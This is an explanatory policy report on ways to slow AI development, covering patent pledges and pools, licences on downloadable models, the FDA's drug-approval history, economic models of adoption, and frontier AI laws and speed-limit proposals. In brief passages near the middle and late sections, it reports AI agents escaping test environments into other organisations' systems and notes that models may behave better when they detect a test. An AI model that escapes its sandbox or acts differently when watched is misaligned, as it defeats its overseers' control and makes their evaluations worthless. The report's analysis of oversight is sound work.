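In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI promises to use its patents only defensively. The promise does not protect anyone who threatens OpenAI with a claim, helps someone else do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users". In *The Substance of OpenAI's Patent Pledge* (2024), Crouch thought the promise might be more of a public relations move than a meaningful commitment. MBHB's *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) also criticised how broad the exceptions are.

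The exception for harm could let OpenAI sue a reckless competitor, but OpenAI would decide for itself who was reckless. Without that exception, the promise would leave OpenAI almost no chance of using patents to restrain others.

Most owners of AI patents have not sued. Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn't Started—But It's Coming Fast* (2026) counted more than 32,000 American patents granted in 2025 in a category that includes neural networks and machine learning, but only 53 lawsuits filed over such patents that year. In lawsuits that had produced an outcome, the parties had usually settled or dropped the case, or the defendant had shown that the patent was invalid. More lawsuits may follow, as they did several years after smartphones went on sale.

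Some leading companies are sharing patents to move faster. In April 2026, Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft announced the Shared AI License Foundation, or SAIL. Members give each other royalty-free licenses to their patents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Scherer (2026), in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, reported that SAIL had nine members, each paying $25,000 a year, and that OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI had not joined. The Shared AI License Foundation (2026) says it wants to clear the way for "rapid AI development".

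Amodei called for slower progress five months later. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because a company can want both fewer lawsuits and more careful AI development by everyone. SAIL could have made access to its patents depend on safety precautions, but its published aims concern speed and legal costs. Such conditions could have created antitrust problems, because competitors would have set them together.

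Frontier developers still keep many of their most valuable training methods as trade secrets. Trade secret law prohibits stealing a method but not working it out independently, so the owner cannot use it to impose conditions on a rival that makes the same discovery. According to Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge*, the pledge does not limit OpenAI's rights under trade secret, copyright or contract law. It covers only patents, which may be the legal protection OpenAI needs least.

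### Could someone patent a dangerous method and refuse to license it?

Very few people have proposed using patents to slow AI, and there seems to be no detailed plan from 2025 or 2026. Most of the discussion is in short internet forum posts.

One of them, *Patent Trolling to Save the World*, borrows its name from "patent trolls", companies that make money by suing over patents instead of selling products. A researcher who discovered a way to make AI more dangerous would patent it and refuse to let anyone use it. Or a charity could buy such patents from their inventors and sue anyone who infringed them. The post's example is FlashAttention, a method that makes transformers run faster. If a campaigner had owned a patent on it, AI might have been slower and less profitable.

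A reader objected that the patent would publish a method that companies might otherwise have kept secret. This changed the proposer's mind about using the idea against AI risk. Another reader suggested patenting many untested ideas, since inventors can patent an invention without building it. That would avoid the dangerous research but still give companies a list of things to try.

*Could patent trolling delay AI timelines* includes a more practical objection from someone with several software patents. A useful patent must be hard to work around, and its owner must be able to detect infringement. Infringement is usually hard to detect for training methods because companies use them privately. Suppose a patented method would save a company $1 billion, and the owner would have a 10 per cent chance of proving infringement and winning $2 billion. The expected penalty is only $200 million, so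 a company that cares only about money would use the method.

Even a successful lawsuit might not stop the company. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), American courts do not automatically order an infringer to stop, and a patent owner that sells no product often receives only money. The company could then pay and continue, so the patent would make the use more expensive without prohibiting it. The government could also override the patent, as Congress was ready to do with the aircraft patents in 1917.

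A proposal in the journal *Science* by Cason Schmit, Meg Doerr and Jennifer Wagner would use licences to pass safety rules from one AI developer to the next. *How to troll for good* summarises it as a combination of copyleft and patent trolling. Copyleft licences, common in open-source software, require people who distribute modified versions to pass on the same conditions. Similarly, an AI developer that built on a protected model or dataset would have to accept its safety rules and pass them on. An organisation modelled on patent trolls would sue violators.

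Restricting dangerous uses through patents could work faster than legislation, but only if developers need the protected material. Google and OpenAI could build their own replacements more easily than a small company could, so the lawsuits might mainly hurt start-ups, as one reader feared.

### Licences on models that anyone can download

Many developers already release downloadable models under licences that set conditions on their use. These licences rely mainly on copyright and contract rather than patents. They often forbid uses such as harassment, deception, illegal activity and making malicious software. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and several DeepSeek models have had such licences.

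*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. About 12 per cent of these licences restricted how people could use the model, and about 62 per cent were ordinary open-source licences. The paper found that tools for detecting violations were "severely lacking". Software can search a program's code for a model's name, but this does not show whether someone is using the program to deceive people.

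Licence conditions often disappear as other people build on a model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences through 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. When developers built a model into an application, they replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5 per cent of cases. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a similar shift towards permissive terms when people adapted one model into another, and concluded that pressure towards openness outweighed the fear of legal action.

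These studies measure whether developers pass on the terms, not how often people use models for forbidden purposes. But a user who never sees a condition is unlikely to follow it, and someone planning a cyberattack would probably ignore it even if they saw it.

Most of these clauses also restrict what people do with a model rather than how quickly they build a better one. Meta's Llama 2 licence came closer to limiting development because it prohibited using the model or its output to improve other large language models. Meta relaxed this rule in 2024.

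A company that runs a model only on its own computers has much more control, because it can monitor customers and cut off those who break its terms. Even so, Chinese laboratories used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Anthropic's models. Anthropic could close the accounts it found, but it could not take back the answers the laboratories had already collected.

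## Drug approval in the United States after 1962

A country's law on what may be sold binds every company that wants to sell there, whereas licence conditions bind only people who need the licence. Since 1962, drug companies have had to convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug works, not only that it is safe, before they can sell it. The number of new drugs fell by more than half after the law changed. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall the law caused and whether the law benefited patients.

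### Thalidomide

In September 1960, the drug company Merrell applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Doctors abroad also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* reports that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had only recently joined.

American law at the time required companies to show that a drug was safe, but they could start selling it after 60 days if the FDA did not object. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) notes that seven full-time and four part-time reviewers handled every application, so a drug could reach the market because a reviewer missed the deadline. Kelsey thought Merrell had not proved thalidomide safe, though she didn't know that it harmed unborn children. She kept asking for better evidence while the company complained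 about the delay.

In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. Some were American, because Merrell had handed out the drug in the United States for experimental use. About 20,000 Americans took it in unregulated trials, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

The FDA never rejected thalidomide. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, argues that the agency might well have approved it eventually, and cites two drug researchers who thought that even the 1962 rules would not have kept it off the market. Kelsey's delay protected Americans mainly because it gave time for evidence of harm to arrive from countries where the drug was already on sale.

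### What the law required

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating a different problem since 1959, which was that companies charged high prices for new drugs that often worked no better than old ones. Thalidomide gave his bill the support it needed. Congress passed it unanimously in October 1962, with these main changes:

- A company had to prove that a drug was effective for its intended use, with evidence from well-controlled studies.
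- It could not sell the drug until the FDA approved it, however long that took.
- It had to submit its plans for human trials, which the FDA could change or stop.
- People in the trials had to give informed consent.

Drug testing now usually has these stages:

| Stage | People who take the drug | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | None | Is it safe enough to try on people? |
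| Phase 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | What dose can people tolerate? |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? |
| FDA review | No new group | Does the evidence support the company's claims? |
| After approval | Anyone with a prescription | Are there rare or slow harms? |

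*FDA Facilitated Regulatory Pathways* found a median of about seven years between a company's application to begin human trials and the drug's approval.

### How approval changes a race

Suppose two companies invent similar drugs at the same time, and a proper trial takes three years. Without a regulator, a company could gain a three-year lead by skipping the trial, but the FDA requires both companies to run it. If one runs a sloppy trial in two years and the FDA then demands a proper one, that company finishes two years behind its careful rival. Foreign companies must meet the same requirement to sell in the United States, so the rule covers many of the outsiders that an agreement among companies would miss.

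Requiring approval doesn't remove the advantage of being first. A company that invents a drug a year before its rival and tests it just as quickly will still reach the market a year earlier. It also has a reason to hurry through the trials, because its patent usually keeps running during them.

The wait makes the prize smaller. In the earlier example from Loury's model, four firms raced for a prize of 100. If the winner had to wait five years to sell the invention, the prize would be worth about 61 at the time of the invention, and two firms would enter instead of four. Making the invention would then take an average of 30 months instead of 15. The cost of trials would discourage firms further.

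The economist Marc Law points out that this cost can also raise the profits of existing companies by keeping out new firms and products.

### Peltzman's attack on the law

The best-known criticism of the 1962 law came from the economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. He began with the number of drugs that companies introduced each year:

| Average per year | 1951–62 | 1963–70 |
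|---|---|---|
| Drugs with a new active ingredient | 41.5 | 16.1 |
| New combinations and duplicates of existing drugs | 297.9 | 94.4 |

Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have been introduced without the law. He assumed that companies want more drugs on the market when prescriptions and spending on doctors rise, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number already there. He fitted this model to the years 1948 to 1962 and projected it forward. It predicted about 41 new active ingredients a year after 1962. The actual number averaged 25 fewer, and he attributed the whole difference to the law.

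Peltzman then estimated what patients had lost, measuring a buyer's benefit from a drug as the difference between what it was worth to them and what they paid. One year's new drugs produced about $52 million of this benefit annually before the law and about $10 million afterwards. Since people use a drug for many years, he put the total loss from each year's missing drugs at about $420 million.

He weighed this against the money that patients no longer wasted on useless drugs. If many drugs introduced before 1962 had been useless, he reasoned, doctors would have found out and sales would have dropped within about four years. Sales hardly dropped, so he estimated the waste at only $0.4 million in a drug's first year. He concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

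Peltzman also looked at the American Medical Association's drug reviews. By his count, they cast doubt on 16 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 and 9 of 94 from 1964 to 1970, either because the drugs might not work or because something cheaper worked as well. The estimated waste was still much smaller than the benefits of the missing drugs. He thought an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same results as the law.

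### How much did the law cause?

Peltzman's own figures show that the number of new active ingredients had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. He replied that his model explains this drop. But he had fitted the model to those same years, with only 15 observations, so explaining the drop is weak evidence for the model's forecasts.

New drugs also became scarcer in Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness until the 1970s. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. If that ratio had stayed at 1.13, the United States would have introduced about 33 new drugs a year in the late 1960s instead of 15. By this rough calculation, the 1962 law explains around two-thirds of the fall from the 1959–62 average of 43.5 a year. The true share could be higher, because most new British drugs came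 from firms that also sold in the United States, so the American law may have held back new drugs in Britain too.

Peltzman's estimate of waste is less convincing than his count of drugs. Many patients get better without treatment, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years and believe it works, which is why drug trials need a comparison group. His estimate also mostly leaves out new combinations of old drugs, a type of product the American Medical Association criticised heavily. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed more than 3,000 products approved before 1962, and the FDA eventually found about 1,000 of them ineffective.

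His article also leaves out the law's effect on safety. A complete account would include the disasters that better trials prevented, though nobody can count them.

The delays did keep some valuable drugs from patients. According to a Cato Institute article, the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. More recently, *Peltzman Revisited* found that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". But delay does more harm than usual during a pandemic, so this doesn't show that the FDA should approve every drug as quickly.

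### Paying for faster reviews

In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and the fees paid for more reviewers. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency doctors, reports that the application fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to almost $2.4 million in 2016.

*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) found that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before the fees to 9.9 months after another reform in 2012. Approvals rose from an average of 23 a year to 45. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the shorter reviews as evidence that AI regulation need not sacrifice innovation.

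The FDA gained some of its speed by hiring people and some by requiring less evidence. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the drugs approved after the 2012 reform had used at least one special designation or faster pathway. Under some pathways, the FDA can approve a drug on weaker evidence, such as evidence that it shrinks tumours rather than that it extends life. A faster review also shortens only the last part of a process that still takes about seven years.

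The evidence on safety is mixed. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* describes a study by Carpenter and colleagues, who found that after 1992 the FDA made many approvals just before its deadlines, and that these drugs had more safety problems later. But *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* reports that companies and regulators withdrew under 2 per cent of the drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011. *How safe are new drugs?* found that the share of drugs withdrawn in Canada did not change between 1990 and 2009.

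A low rate of drug withdrawals could mean that regulators blocked the dangerous drugs, that there were few to block, or that nobody noticed the harm.

### When it pays to adopt a technology slowly

The FDA delays one product at a time. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines whether society should also slow a technology that could be used throughout the economy, such as AI.

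In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one is evidence that none will.

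In the main example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous at the start, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. If nothing goes wrong, the estimated chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. A sector should switch to the technology when the extra output this year exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance of a disaster this year, multiplied by the chance of being unable to switch back and by the lasting damage from being stuck. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first.

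It is best to adopt the new technology very slowly. If it grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the whole economy should take about 40 years to adopt it. If it grows 1.8 points faster, adoption should take almost 60 years. A sector in which a disaster would cost three times its output should switch after about 35 years in the first case and 48 in the second.

When the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. It does more damage if it goes wrong, and most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little. Faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner only if little damage is possible. The exact figures are of little use for AI, whose dangers could appear much sooner than in 20 years.

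Companies adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. The standard remedy is a tax equal to the harm they ignore, but that harm differs between sectors. Suppose a disaster would do 1 unit of damage to a social media company and 5 to society, but 2 to a factory and 2 to society. Under any single tax rate, the social media company adopts the technology first, although it should adopt it last. Acemoglu and Lensman show that the government can do better than an unregulated market by temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors and letting the others choose freely.

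Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found another problem with a tax. Developers disagree about the risks, and the regulator cannot see what each one believes. They propose a process close to the FDA's, in which the regulator decides whether an AI system can be released immediately or needs an experiment first, and after the experiment decides whether to release or withdraw it.

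### What if people learn only by using it?

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger over time, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite and often reaches the opposite conclusion.

Suppose that using AI for one period brings a benefit of 1 but has a 30 per cent chance of also causing damage of 4. The expected result is a loss of 0.2, so a cautious government would wait. But waiting provides no information about whether the AI is harmful. If full use does provide it, the government can stop after one period if the AI is harmful and continue if it is safe. With the second period weighted at 0.9, the 70 per cent chance of continuing is worth 0.63, so using AI immediately is worth 0.43 overall.

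This depends on being able to reverse adoption. Gans finds that if nobody can, learning makes an optimistic government more careful and may lead a pessimistic one to adopt some AI. With the same payoffs and a 20 per cent chance of damage, the government would adopt AI fully if it could not learn, but only about 69 per cent of the way if it could. With a 26 per cent chance of damage, it would not adopt AI at all if it could not learn, but would go about 47 per cent of the way if it could.

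The thalidomide case supports both sides of this argument. The United States learned of the drug's harms while waiting to approve it, but only because other countries were already using it. If every country had waited for evidence from the others, the evidence would have had to come from trials.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. A company knows more than the regulator about its technology, gains more than society if it succeeds and may ignore some of the harm if it fails. The paper shows that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the company can expand the technology in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The cap restrains a company that is too eager, but still lets one with private bad news go slower. Society should welcome that slowdown, since the company is more eager to expand than society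 is.

Drug trials already work somewhat like this. A company may give a new drug to 50 people, then several hundred, then several thousand, and must stop if the results are bad. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say how high the cap for AI should be or who should set it.

### Why AI is harder to approve

A drug company has to name the condition its drug treats, so the FDA can ask for a measurable result. In a trial of a blood pressure drug, researchers can give the drug to half the patients and count the strokes in each group. An AI company sells the same model to programmers, doctors and students, and customers find uses that nobody tested. A trial may show that the model helps doctors diagnose patients without showing whether it would help someone attack a power grid.

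Large trials would also give less assurance about AI models than about medicines. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, its true rate is probably below one in 1,000. For most medicines this is good enough, because each patient's reaction affects only that patient. A model that causes a catastrophe once in a million uses could easily pass a trial of the same size, but with a billion users it would soon cause one. People who want to misuse a model also keep trying new methods, and a model may behave better when it detects a test.

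Drug testing and AI development also have very different timescales. If OpenAI had started seven years of testing in November 2022 instead of releasing ChatGPT, it would still have three years left. A regulator could use a much shorter test, but might then miss harms that develop slowly, such as students learning less.

The biggest difference between drugs and AI models is that a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. A drug in a locked laboratory harms nobody outside, but Anthropic's models have entered other organisations' systems from a test environment. In Gan's model of the AI race, training ever stronger models causes half of the danger at full speed, and three-quarters of the total danger falls in the second half of the climb in ability, which lasts only about three months. A rule that applied only to sales would leave companies free to train those models and use them for research.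 It might slow the companies by delaying the income that pays for chips, but it could also leave the public and outside researchers with much weaker models than the companies use themselves.

Requiring more safety work is not enough in Gan's model either. If every company had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 per cent, because the companies would still race.

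The permission a company needs before it tests a drug on people is therefore probably the part of drug law that fits AI best. Congress added this control because thousands of Americans had taken thalidomide before anyone approved it. Some proposals for AI, such as those in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), would require approval before training. A drug company can support its request with results from animal tests. An AI company could offer results from a smaller model, but the regulator would have to judge whether the larger one might have abilities the smaller one lacked.

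## Laws on frontier AI models

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires AI companies to get approval before releasing a new model, whereas the FDA requires it for new drugs. The EU, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, but these mostly require companies to describe their precautions, follow them and report accidents. A company could comply with these laws and still develop AI about as fast as it wanted.

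Several proposals from 2026 would go further. Amodei, for example, wants governments to be able to block dangerous training runs and the law to require a waiting period before a new model can help build the next one.

### What companies must already do

All three laws cover models based on the number of computing operations used to train them. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU law and 10²⁶ in the two state laws.

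| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with yearly revenue over $500 million | The same as in California |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | No undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
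| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can the regulator stop a model? | Yes | No | No |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's law is very similar, but it also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

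The EU's rules cover more companies and more kinds of harm. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the main duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

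The EU postponed part of the Act in 2026, but not these duties. The delay applies to "high-risk" uses of AI, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives scoring exams and sorting job applications as examples. Most of the high-risk rules now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the general-purpose rules.

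The EU is also the only one of the three that can directly slow a company down. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can evaluate a model before its release and restrict access to the European market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed a voluntary code of practice under the Act. Signatories promise not to go ahead with a model if its risks are unacceptable, but each company defines "unacceptable" for its own models.

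### Early enforcement

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

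Some of the questions concerned that summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties apply to models on the European market, while these agents escaped from tests inside the companies. If the companies successfully argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests, the EU will have much less control over what they do before releasing a model.

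The AI Office is also small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. That is about three times as many people as the FDA had reviewing drugs when thalidomide came up for review, but a frontier model has far more uses than a drug like thalidomide. The office does not seem to have fined anyone yet.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, and California does not seem to have fined any developer so far.

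California's largest fine, $1 million, would barely matter to a frontier developer. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year earns that much in less than eleven minutes. The largest European fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue. The company might still accept that fine if rushing a model out would win it a large share of the market. Losing access to the European market would be a far more serious threat.

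### The clause that legislators dropped

California and New York both considered laws that could have stopped the release of a model. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53, which became law a year later, has no such ban. New York's legislature included a similar ban in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after legislators had agreed to remove the ban and bring the text closer to SB 53.

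Anthropic supported transparency laws in both states. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that stricter laws had seemed premature in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear or how to test for them. Legislators could easily have written rules that created a lot of paperwork and missed the main risks. Transparency would give them the evidence to write better rules later. By June he thought it was time to write those rules, partly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI could threaten cybersecurity.

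### Amodei's two plans

His June plan would treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft, which need a government certificate before they can carry passengers. Models trained with more than a certain amount of computation would have to pass tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. A government agency could run the tests itself or authorise and inspect private testers. If a model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block or reverse its release.

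Private testers could probably adapt faster than a government agency. But if companies choose and pay their own testers, a lenient tester may attract the most customers, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw a tester's licence.

The June plan mainly covered releases. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would also cover what companies do internally. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

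| Principle | What someone would check | Who would check | What would happen if it went badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Alignment, monitoring and security before each new frontier model's training or internal use | The company | It would have to disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Whether a model poses an unacceptable risk | A government agency or licensed testers | The government could block its release, training or internal use |
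| Embedded evaluators | Whether safety practices are adequate and work as the company describes | Outsiders with employee-like access | Their findings could support a decision to block |
| Speed limit | Whether a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones | A qualified agency, which could also lengthen the wait | The company could not yet use it to improve future models |
| Pacing | Whether safety and security have kept up with a model's abilities | Possibly a federal centre for AI standards | The government could block training or deployment |

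Only the power to block, the speed limit and the pacing thresholds would directly limit how fast a company could develop AI. The other measures would help the government use these three well.

Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for decisions to block a model, so that officials cannot make them secretly or arbitrarily. Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable, because the science of assessing the risks is still poor. He would still rather leave the decision to the government than to a company that profits from going ahead.

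### How a speed limit would work

Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, without any human involvement or understanding. He does not object to companies using AI to write code and filter training data, as they already do. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

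Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Researchers could keep working with an older model during the wait.

The delay therefore depends on how much the new model would speed up research. If it makes research *s* times as fast as the old model did, a wait of *W* days delays progress by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. For example, if the new model makes research 20 per cent faster, the work researchers do with the old model during a 75-day wait would have taken 62.5 days with the new one, so the wait delays progress by 12.5 days.

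| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 12.5 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 4.7 days | 25 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 37.5 days |

This is a useful property in a speed limit, because the waits slow companies only a little while AI is a modest help, and much more once each model greatly speeds up work on the next. If companies finished new models faster than the waits ran out, their researchers would also fall several models behind, which would increase the delay.

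In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström argues that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted for itself is absurdly short. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude lead to an AI that nobody can stop, the waits would gain humanity at most 84 days, assuming for the sake of argument that all progress stops during each wait. If research continues and each generation is 20 per cent faster, the total is only 14 days. On those same assumptions, six of the 75-day waits in the legal version would gain two and a half months, so even the legal wait would need to be much longer to gain the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

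Legislators would also have to decide when the wait begins, what counts as "significantly" more capable and how to punish violations. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) offers a more detailed design. A developer would regularly save a version of the model during training and send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies those exact weights. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear when many agents work together.

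The rule would cover a model once any saved version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A company could not avoid the wait by making many small improvements, because they would add up. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one version early, for example to stop a model already causing damage.

annawang would let the developer continue training during the wait. Otherwise, she argues, developers would save fewer versions for testing, and their research methods would keep improving in the meantime, so training could speed ahead when it resumed. This makes the rule easier for companies to accept, but it also means that a much stronger model may be nearly ready by the time the wait ends. The AI Futures Project has suggested a far stricter version, in which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI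 research.

### What should the law measure?

A law on the pace of AI development needs a measure of progress that companies cannot easily manipulate. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

Pachocki proposed that each company adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Loss measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its loss is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.08. If the probability rises to one in seven, the loss falls to about 1.95.

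Companies would adopt these limits individually, but a law could also impose them. Companies can measure a model's loss before they finish the model, so a regulator could act earlier than if it had to test the final product.

Kaplan warns that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its model much better at hacking. A regulator would also need to test every model on the same text and keep that text secret, because a model is unusually good at predicting text it was trained on.

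People who want a slowdown also disagree about whether to limit the resources for AI research or the models it produces. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei is open to capping the computing power companies use for research but prefers to block models that lack matching safeguards. Blocking those models would give companies a reason to invest in safety, because they could move faster by making their models safer. Amodei suggests that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was necessary.

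Westover (2026) objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* to blocking models that lack a convincing safety argument. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects companies would continue dangerous work with official approval. A rule that stops companies only when they are close to danger may also act too late.

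This is a strong objection to relying on safety arguments alone. A cap on computing power needs no agreement about whether a model is safe, and inspectors can check it by counting chips. But a cap slows careful and careless companies equally. Researchers would also drop their least useful experiments first, so halving their computing power would probably cut their progress by less than half. A law could start with a cap and raise it for companies that met agreed safety milestones, which would keep some of the incentive Amodei wants.

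### Common standards or a ban

In September 2026, OpenAI called for US-led technical standards. Common standards would make it easier to compare companies and harder for a company to choose a test that makes it look good. They would slow AI development only if a law made companies wait until they met the standards. Without such a law, a company that failed to meet them would face bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. Standards could also speed up releases, because companies would know what they had to do.

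Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on the most advanced AI would leave officials with fewer decisions about individual models than a flexible standard would, and no company could avoid it by making a clever safety argument. But Congress would still have to define "most advanced", choose someone to inspect data centres and set penalties severe enough to deter a company that expected to earn billions.

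Much would depend on how a ban defined the prohibited systems. A ban on training above 10²⁶ operations would be fairly easy to check but would cover many models that are already in use or have close successors. A ban on AI that surpasses human scientists would not affect current products, but a developer might not know it had broken the law until it had built the system. A ban also gives up the benefits of the prohibited systems, which is one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause.

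### Washington against the states

The main fight in Congress has been over whether federal law should preempt, or override, state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and the White House and its allies in Congress renewed their efforts to pass a preemption law in June 2026.

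Supporters of preemption reasonably object that fifty states could demand fifty different reports and tests for the same model, which would create a lot of work without making it any safer. But preemption without a federal safety law would remove the existing state rules and leave nothing in their place.

Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier models but would accept federal law overriding more state laws on ordinary questions such as labelling AI-generated content.

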